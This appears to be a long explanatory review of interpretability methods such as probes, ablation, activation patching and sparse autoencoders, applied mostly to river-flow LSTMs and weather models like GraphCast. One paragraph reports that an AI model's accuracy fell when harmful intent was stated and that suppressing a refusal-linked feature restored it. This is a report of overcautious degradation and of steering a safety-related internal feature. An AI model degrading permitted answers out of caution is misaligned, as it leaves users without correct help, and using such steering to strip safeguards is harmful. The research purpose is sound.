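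In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues also inserted a letter into strings at random. The networks only had to compare the first letters of two strings, yet a probe could tell considerably better than chance whether the inserted letter was present. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information. A probe's score for tense was the same whether or not tense could help, so it could not show whether the networks trained on mixed tenses used tense, though these results do not prove that those networks ignored it.

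### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* tests use by deleting what a probe has found. For a yes-or-no property, the deletion removes the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$
\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w
$$

Other directions may still carry the property, so the method trains a new probe on the altered states, removes its directions too, and repeats this until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. The researchers applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The model was right 94 percent of the time before the removal. They also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

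| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Random directions removed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

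A probe identified the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 4 or 5, which is good evidence that BERT used information in that part of the state. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall in accuracy to 7.1 percent suggests, because the procedure left only 30 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm.

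The researchers also gave the deleted labels back and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the procedure had also removed other information.

The finding about phrases also has limits. BERT may have used phrase boundaries only in an earlier layer. When the study hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in most of BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, more than random removal did.

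Deleting a property from a model's state can mislead when that property is correlated with another. In the river model with $y = 3T$, suppose cold days nearly always have snow. A probe for snow trained with a penalty on large weights may then split its weight between the snow and temperature entries, as $w = (1, -1)$. Removing this direction from the standardised state (3, 1) gives (2, 2), and the output rises from 3 to 6. The deletion was meant to remove snow, but it also changed the temperature, which is all the output depends on.

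### Switching off attention heads

Researchers can also remove a component of the network without first choosing a property to look for. To test an attention head, they replace its output, run the rest of the network and measure the change in the prediction. Kadem and Zheng describe how Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for each of BERT's 144 heads by setting the head's output to zero. Most heads contributed little, and those with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

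If setting an attention head's output to zero changes the model's prediction a lot, the rest of the trained network relies on that output being near its usual value. The head may still carry little information about the input. Suppose it always outputs about 5 and a later layer subtracts 5. Setting the output to zero then shifts everything after it by an amount that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs avoids this problem, but creates another for a head that outputs 0 for half of its inputs and 10 for the other half, because that head never outputs the average, 5.

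A small change in the output after an intervention is just as hard to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate. Suppose head A supplies 10 units of snowmelt, and a later head B supplies 10 minus whatever A has already supplied. If A is removed, B supplies all 10 units and the total stays the same, even though the intact model was using A.

| Change | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
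| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A removed | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B removed | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A removed, B held at its original value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both shows that the prediction needs at least one of them, and holding B fixed shows that it normally depends on A.

Another approach, which Kadem and Zheng attribute to Voita and colleagues (2019), uses training to find which heads to switch off, with a penalty that encourages the model to rely on fewer of them. This is much faster than testing each head separately. But if the rest of the network adapts during this training, the result shows which heads the adapted network can do without, rather than the original. Retraining after removing pixels has a similar problem, because it also tests a new network.

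### Copying activations between runs

Activation copying, usually called activation patching, replaces an internal value with one from a real run, so the value itself is never strange. To test where a river model carries information about snow, a researcher would

1. run the model on a snowy winter and save its internal vectors;
2. run it on the same weather with the snowfall removed;
3. repeat the second run with one saved vector copied in from the first;
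4. measure how far the prediction moves towards that of the snowy run.

A common measure of the last step is

$$
R = \frac{y_{\text{copied}} - y_{\text{no snow}}}{y_{\text{snow}} - y_{\text{no snow}}}
$$

If the model predicts a flow of 80 with snow and 20 without, and copying one vector raises the prediction from 20 to 65, then $R$ is 0.75. The copied vector is enough to produce three quarters of the difference in that run. This does not show that the model needs the vector, because other parts may carry the same information.

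Copying too much makes the test trivial, because an LSTM's later predictions depend on its past only through its output vector and its memory. Copying both at the end of winter would always give $R = 1$ if the two runs had the same weather afterwards, even if the memory contained nothing like a snow total. Copying too little can combine one run's snow with the other run's soil moisture, and the network may never have processed such a combination before.

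Barez and colleagues describe a more selective version that copies only the part of the state along a probe's direction. If the output moves as predicted, the model can use what lies in that direction. But the direction may not be the one it normally uses. Suppose a state has two entries, $a$ and $b$. Entry $a$ equals the snow, but the output ignores it. Entry $b$ is zero in every ordinary run, but the output would equal $b$ if it ever changed. The snowy state is (10, 0) and the snowless one is (0, 0), so both give an output of zero. Copying along the direction (1, 1) turns the snowless state into

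$$
(0,0) + \frac{10 \times 1 + 0 \times 1}{1^2 + 1^2}\,(1,1) = (5, 5)
$$

and the output rises to 5. The experiment appears to have found how snow affects the prediction, although snow has no effect on the prediction in any ordinary run. Among all directions, (1, 1) also produces the largest effect here, so a search for the most effective direction would select it. Comparing the copied state with states from ordinary runs would expose the fault, because $b$ is never 5 in any of them.

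### Scaling features from a sparse autoencoder

Probes can find only properties that someone has thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns its own list of features, usually many more than the state has entries. In its basic form it computes

$$
z = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_j z_j d_j
$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction in the state. Training minimises

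$$
\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j
$$

with each $d_j$ held at length 1. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to the real state. The second penalises strength, so that only a few features are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a feature most and give it a name.

The name is a hypothesis, which they can test by scaling the feature while the model runs:

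$$
\tilde h = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_j d_j
$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. If a feature in a river model represents snow, doubling it in March should raise the predicted spring flow but barely change the predicted flood from a summer storm.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but adding a statement of harmful intent to each question reduced its accuracy to 48.1 percent. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal, found with a crosscoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder), raised accuracy back to 93 percent. The result is preliminary, but it is more persuasive than producing a new behaviour by amplifying a feature, because the model was already making the mistake before anyone intervened.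 Suppressing a feature too far can make its strength negative, which never happens in an ordinary run, so setting it to exactly zero is a cleaner test.

The penalty can also merge properties that usually occur together. If snow and cold nearly always coincide, representing the state (1, 1) takes a total strength of 2 with separate features, but only about 1.41 with one "winter" feature along the diagonal. Scaling that feature changes both snow and cold, so a rise in predicted flow cannot be attributed to snow. Barez and colleagues also report, as a known failure, that the features can depend on the random seed used to initialize the autoencoder.

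Sparse autoencoders also leave out part of the state. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's state in one layer with the best reconstructions then available usually degraded its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The scaling formula above avoids this damage because it changes the original state and keeps the part the autoencoder missed, but an explanation written only in terms of the features still omits that part.

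### Whether one account is right

The case for sparse autoencoders rests partly on *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping patterns, so that one neuron responds to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for this and can study the neurons directly. Preliminary audits of one large language model suggested that about 90 percent of its neurons' positive and negative responses have one main role. An earlier project of Cammarata's found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in 2023. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one role.

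*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. This result bears on faithfulness more directly than the audits do, because a description can predict perfectly when a neuron responds without showing whether the response affects the output.

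Two different accounts can also be equally correct. Suppose a state is $(a, b)$ and the output is $a + b$. One account has two quantities that each contribute to the output. Another defines $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$, so that $u$ determines the output and $v$ has no effect on it. Both accounts predict the effect of every change to the state exactly, so no intervention on the state can distinguish them. Neurons are more plausible as natural units where the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, but many internal states, including the sums that carry information between a transformer's layers, have no such preferred units.

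If researchers allow complicated mappings between a network's internal states and a proposed algorithm, almost any algorithm can fit. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough mapping can match a chosen algorithm even to a network with random weights. Researchers can prevent this by allowing only linear mappings, but they must then assume that networks store their variables linearly.

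Researchers still cannot fully explain how large models work internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced chains of features through Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable practical results.

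Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December. The team's main long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey points to a growing need to investigate particular cases of unwanted behaviour, monitor reasoning that models do not write out, and anticipate how training will affect whether models behave as intended. An investigation of one behaviour can succeed with a partial account of the model's mechanisms, provided that interventions confirm the part it relies on.

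## Snow, soil moisture and storms inside river and weather models

Snow and soil water can affect a river months after the precipitation fell, so keeping track of them should help an LSTM predict the river's flow. Probes have found information about both in the memory of such networks, but nobody seems to have altered that memory to see whether the predictions depend on it. Researchers have done this kind of experiment on weather models, strengthening and weakening predicted storms by changing features inside the network.

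### Memory cells in two American rivers

In the *NeuralHydrology* study, Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM with only 10 memory cells for each of two US basins. In one basin, 56 percent of precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing, and in the other, none does. They correlated each cell with the amount of water stored in snow, in the upper soil and in the ground. The dataset had no measurements of these stores, so they used values simulated by a conventional river model.

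In both basins, several cells had correlations above 0.5 with the soil and groundwater stores, and some cells in the snowy basin also correlated strongly with snow. For the cell that matched snow best, integrated gradients showed that precipitation raised its value, sunlight lowered it, and the weather mattered only around or below freezing. A snow store should behave this way, but the analysis covered only one year-long input.

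The correlations are weaker evidence. Kratzert and colleagues calculated them over one year of input at a time and then averaged them, so a cell that merely followed the seasons could match snow well. The correlations also did not reflect how important each store was. Slow flow, which comes mainly from groundwater, makes up 44 percent of the river's flow in the snow-free basin and 66 percent in the snowy one, yet cells matched groundwater more closely in the snow-free basin. Kratzert and colleagues could not explain this.

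### Probes in 669 British catchments

An LSTM can spread one quantity over several memory cells, so Lees and colleagues probed all the cells together. They trained one LSTM with 64 cells on 669 catchments in Great Britain, using precipitation, temperature, potential evapotranspiration (PET) and 21 fixed attributes of each catchment. They then used linear probes to predict soil moisture at four depths and the water held as snow, with one probe per quantity shared across all catchments. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions that a land-surface model computes from past weather.

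Lees and colleagues ran two controls. They paired each catchment's soil moisture with the LSTM's memory for a different catchment, and they shifted the memory by 180 days. The table shows the correlations between the probes' estimates and the targets.

| Soil depth | Correct memory | Memory for another catchment | Memory shifted 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
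| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The main analysis gives slightly different scores for the correct memory, including 0.77 for the deepest layer. For snow, the median correlation was 0.84 across the 33 catchments where more than 5 percent of precipitation falls as snow. Lees and colleagues describe this as 84 percent of the variance, but a 0.84 correlation corresponds to about 71 percent. A snow probe trained on all 669 catchments found nothing, because most have so little snow.

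The correct memory clearly did better than either control. But memory for the wrong catchment still gave correlations of around 0.7, so much of the signal is weather and seasonality that all of Britain shares. The 180-day shift also does not fully remove the seasons. A yearly cycle shifted by half a year is the same cycle upside down, so a probe fitted to the shifted data can reverse the signs of its weights. This may be why the third layer still scored 0.63.

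The linear probes tracked changes in soil moisture well but got each catchment's average level wrong, an error that correlation ignores. A small nonlinear probe largely corrected this error, and Lees and colleagues infer that the LSTM's memory also contains the average level. But the LSTM receives each catchment's fixed attributes, so the probe may instead have learned to recognise catchments and memorised an average for each. Hewitt and Liang's control task exposed the same kind of memorisation in language probes.

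The median correlation dropped to 0.64 when the target was satellite estimates of soil moisture. This drop may be due more to the targets than to the LSTM, because the median correlation between the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land's top layer is only 0.50.

### Whether recent weather would do as well

Lees and colleagues did not compare their probes with probes on the raw weather or on an untrained LSTM. For soil moisture, this is a serious gap. Suppose a soil store keeps a fraction $k$ of its water each day, gains the precipitation $P$ and loses the evaporation $E$. Then

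$$
s_t = k\,s_{t-1} + P_t - E_t = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} k^j\,(P_{t-j} - E_{t-j})
$$

The sum on the right is a linear function of past weather, so a linear probe with a long enough weather record could recover this store exactly without the LSTM. Real soil is more complicated, because it can fill up and because it loses water more slowly when dry. But ERA5-Land's soil moisture is itself calculated from weather, without soil measurements. A probe on a few months of precipitation and PET might therefore score nearly as well as the probe on the LSTM's memory.

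The same comparison would be more informative for snow, which a linear probe cannot compute from the weather.

Lees and colleagues argue that information about stored snow and soil moisture must be useful to the LSTM, since training adjusts its memory to reduce errors in predicted flow. They conclude that the model gets the right results for physically plausible reasons. But Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can encode information that isn't needed for their task. Wi and Steinschneider also found that LSTMs tested around the Great Lakes predicted flow well but responded wrongly to warming.

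A researcher could test whether the memory works as a snow store by shifting it along the probe's direction on 1 March until the probe indicates 50 mm more snow, then running the model on with the same weather. If the memory does work this way, the predicted flow should stay the same until the thaw and then rise by a total of at most 50 mm. Extra flow during a freezing week would count against the idea. Neither Kratzert and colleagues nor Lees and colleagues ran this kind of test, and no later one is known.

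The nearest equivalent is in *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024), which removed storage units and their flow paths from a small network that models a river and conserves water. The network's predictions became much worse. However, the network is not an LSTM, and the loss of accuracy does not show what the removed units had stored.

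In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026) trained a network to recognise six types of flood, such as delayed snowmelt, from an LSTM's internal state. A simpler model that combined these types with catchment attributes reproduced the LSTM's high-flow predictions fairly well, with a median NSE of 0.70. But the LSTM receives snow and soil moisture as inputs, so the result is not evidence that an LSTM learns to track them from weather data.

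### Built-in stores that change their function

Hydrologists can also build the stores into the network. In a mass-conserving network, each unit holds water, and learned gates determine how much it keeps, passes on or loses. In *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, Wang and Gupta (2026) combined a unit designed for snow with one designed for soil moisture in 513 US catchments. They trained the units separately before tuning the pair to match river flow. They warn that after this tuning the units "need not retain strict process identities". The snow unit can hold water that is not snow without worsening the match to river flow, as long as the water reaches the river at the right time.

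Their results give some support to the warning. Networks with both units were preferred in 116 of the 153 catchments with little or no snow, where the snow unit was presumably representing something other than snow. Wang and Gupta also compared a design with fixed routes for snowmelt with one that learned how to combine the units. The two designs led to the same architecture in only 34 percent of catchments, but to the same number of stores in about 75 percent. Flow records therefore seem to be a better guide to how many stores a model needs than to what each store holds.

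A unit's behaviour also depends on what surrounds it. In *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron* (2024), giving a soil-moisture unit a second, slower outlet reduced the maximum value of its quick-flow gate from 0.052 to 0.038. The unit kept its name but behaved differently, which makes sense because water was now leaving by both routes.

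*Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.8 between satellite soil moisture and the water stores of a network trained only on river flow. In one version, the fast store followed moisture near the surface and the slow store followed moisture around plant roots. In another, both stores matched the root zone more closely. The network also has an outlet for water that never reaches the river. Flow through it followed precipitation and had little relation to estimated evaporation, which a hydrologist would expect it to represent.

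### A hurricane feature in GraphCast

GraphCast, a global weather model from Google DeepMind, is a graph network. It represents the atmosphere as vectors at the nodes of a mesh and passes information along the links between them. The mesh starts as a 20-sided solid with 12 corners. Dividing every triangle into four, six times over, produces 40,962 nodes. GraphCast keeps the links from every stage, so nodes from the early stages also have long links to distant parts of the globe. In each of 16 layers, node $i$ updates its vector of 512 numbers:

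$$
v_i^{(l+1)} = v_i^{(l)} + F\Big(v_i^{(l)},\ \sum_{j \to i} m_{ji}^{(l)}\Big)
$$

Here $m_{ji}$ is the message from node $j$, which depends on the vectors at both nodes and on the link between them, and $F$ is a small learned network. A final stage turns the vectors into a forecast for six hours later, which becomes part of the input for the next step. This version of GraphCast has no attention weights.

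MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors in layer 8. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any node. One feature identified tropical cyclones with an F1 of 0.48, while the best single neuron reached 0.01. They also found features for atmospheric rivers and two that followed the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic.

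The sea-ice features are notable because GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026) found a direction in GraphCast's last layer that matched humidity, but that layer's vectors had to contain humidity information because GraphCast computes its humidity forecast from them. MacMillan and Ouellette stress that they showed only a correlation with sea ice. The ice grows and shrinks once a year, so a feature for cold polar air might look much the same.

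They also trained autoencoders on an untrained GraphCast, a comparison missing from the river studies. The untrained network's features had daily and yearly cycles too, but mainly marked particular regions, while the trained network's features looked much more like weather patterns. They judged this by eye, but it suggests that training added more than the cycles already present in the data.

To test the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its strength by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. The higher the factor, the stronger the storm. At 1.5 the storm grew out of control, but otherwise it kept roughly the same path and weakened after landfall. For moderate changes, wind and pressure also stayed in the physical balance required around a hurricane.

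The feature therefore affects the strength of the predicted storm. The realistic balance is harder to interpret because, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, later layers may have corrected the altered state. Their main experiment also did not compare the feature with others, so it does not show whether changing something else at the same place would have had a similar effect.

### Convection, spin and seven cyclones

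Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, added such a comparison. Using the same autoencoder, they chose a feature that was active where air was rising strongly, a sign of convection, and one that was active where air near the surface was spinning (vorticity). They changed each feature near seven rapidly intensifying cyclones at every step of a four-day forecast:

$$
f' = f + (\alpha - 1)\,\max(f - f_{\text{normal}},\, 0)
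$$

where $f$ is the feature's strength and $f_{\text{normal}}$ is its usual strength at that place and time of year without a storm. If $f$ is 10 and $f_{\text{normal}}$ is 2, setting $\alpha$ to 0 returns the feature to 2, and setting it to 2 raises the feature to 18. Returning a feature to normal is gentler than deleting it, because the new strength is one that occurs in ordinary weather.

Restoring the convection feature to normal reduced the predicted fall in the storms' central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa), and restoring the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. For three control features, the median was below 0.1 hPa. These controls were about as active as the convection features worldwide, but inside the storms they were only about 2 percent as strong, so the intervention had almost nothing to remove. Features that are equally strong inside a storm but have no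 known link to its intensity would make a better control. Gu and Last also used random directions of matching size, but only with a group of three convection features and not in this comparison.

GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast such storms intensify, so Gu and Last also amplified the features, trying values of $\alpha$ up to 3. With the best value for each storm, the median reduction in pressure error was 51 percent for convection and 42 percent for vorticity. A forecaster would not know the best value in advance, so Gu and Last also chose each storm's value from the results for the other six. The table shows the median error in hPa.

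| Choice of $\alpha$ | Convection feature | Vorticity feature |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.40 | 6.51 |
| Best for each storm, in hindsight | 2.37 | 2.54 |
| Chosen from the other six storms | 7.43 | 2.54 |

Amplifying convection no longer helped when the amplification value was chosen using only the other storms' results. For Typhoon Haishen, a value of 1.5 halved the error, but the value chosen from the other storms was 2.5, which raised the error from 4.87 to 12.88 hPa. The vorticity feature still helped under this test, but a standard correction that adds the average error from the other storms did slightly better, at 2.28 hPa, without changing the network's internal state.

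All these errors are measured against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which GraphCast was trained. ERA5's lowest pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so a forecast with a smaller error is closer to ERA5 but may still be far from the real storm.

For Hurricane Ida, doubling a group of convection or vorticity features also raised the strength of MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone feature, by up to 65 percent after two days. These features all belong to layer 8, so the influence probably passes through the forecast, where a stronger storm becomes the next input and the cyclone feature responds to it. The result therefore doesn't establish that GraphCast uses convection to compute the cyclone feature. Holding the cyclone feature at its original strength while amplifying convection would show how much of the effect depends on the cyclone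 feature.

### Heat in a weather transformer

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) applied a similar approach to SONNY, a small weather transformer, using an autoencoder in which each feature learns its own response curve. One feature was active over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave. Adding its direction to the network's internal state raised the 24-hour temperature forecast by up to 1.42 K on average over Europe and by more than 3 K in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added, and temperatures elsewhere barely changed.

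Cheon added the direction at the last full-width transformer block, close to the output. Almost any direction added there might change some part of the forecast, and a nearly proportional response is less surprising than it would be early in the network. Cheon reports no comparison with another direction of the same length. The local response would be impressive if the direction was added across the whole globe, but expected if it was added only over Europe.

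Cheon also describes a circuit in which one first-layer feature excites the heatwave feature and another inhibits it. The evidence is that the two features correlate with the heatwave feature at 0.90 and −0.90 over 500 days spread across two years. However, all three features could be varying with the seasons. Switching off the two first-layer features and measuring the change in the heatwave feature would test the claim directly.

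An ordinary autoencoder trained on the same network had no matching heatwave feature. Its closest candidate was centred 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. The features researchers find can therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as on the network.

### Five autoencoders for one GraphCast

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, measured this dependence by training five autoencoders, which differed only in their random seeds, on each of GraphCast's 16 layers. GraphCast itself stayed the same. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, scoring the match in position as

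$$
F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap M|}{|A| + |M|}
$$

where $A$ is the set of mesh nodes at which a feature is active and $M$ is the set covered by cyclones. A perfect match scores 1.

In layer 8, the best feature's median score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five autoencoders. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308, so one autoencoder had a clear cyclone feature while another had two of almost equal quality. However, all five had several features related to a storm's position, and some of these also matched the pressure pattern around it.

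In the later layers, the best position feature matched the cyclone's location six hours ahead better than its current location, as one would expect partway through a calculation that turns current weather into a forecast. Liu and colleagues note that all these results show correspondence, and only interventions could show whether GraphCast uses the features.

The variation between seeds also affects how to interpret the interventions. Suppose one autoencoder represents convection with a single feature of strength 10, and another splits it into two features of strengths 6 and 4 in the same direction. Removing the largest feature would have a smaller effect with the second autoencoder, even though GraphCast is the same. Gu and Last's figure of 2.5 hPa comes from one autoencoder, and repeating the test with others would show how much of it is due to GraphCast rather than the autoencoder.

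### A feature tied to the mesh

Gu and Last also looked for features unrelated to the weather. They rotated the input atmosphere to new longitudes and checked whether each feature moved with it. Six features stayed at the same mesh nodes through all five rotations. MacMillan and Ouellette had already noticed such *grid-locked* features and suggested an explanation. Nodes from the early stages of the mesh have more and longer links, so GraphCast may represent them differently.

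Removing one grid-locked feature raised the two-day forecast error by 1.50 m, or 19 percent, for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a common measure of large-scale weather. Removing a feature with similar coverage and a fixed pattern over land had almost no effect. Many other grid-locked features mattered less, and the effect varied by weather variable.

The 19 percent does not show that the feature carries information about the weather. The feature is active at the same nodes whatever the weather, so later layers may depend only on a familiar value being there. The land feature partly answers this objection, since its pattern is also fixed and removing it did little harm. But Gu and Last matched the two features for coverage and mesh connections, not for strength. Replacing the grid-locked feature with its average at each node would show whether its variations matter. Gu and Last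 suggest that such features might help spread local information around the globe, but in a preliminary test, removing one barely changed the effects of amplifying vorticity.

A feature's physical meaning is therefore an unreliable guide to whether GraphCast uses it. The model's forecasts depend on a feature that no meteorologist would recognise, and an audit limited to features with physical names would miss it. The land feature has a recognisable pattern but hardly affected the measured error, and amplifying the convection feature in Hurricane Patricia never changed the pressure error by more than 2 percent. GraphCast may still use both, because other features could compensate and a global average can hide a local effect. The vorticity feature, for example, had little effect on the global error but changed the predicted cyclones considerably.
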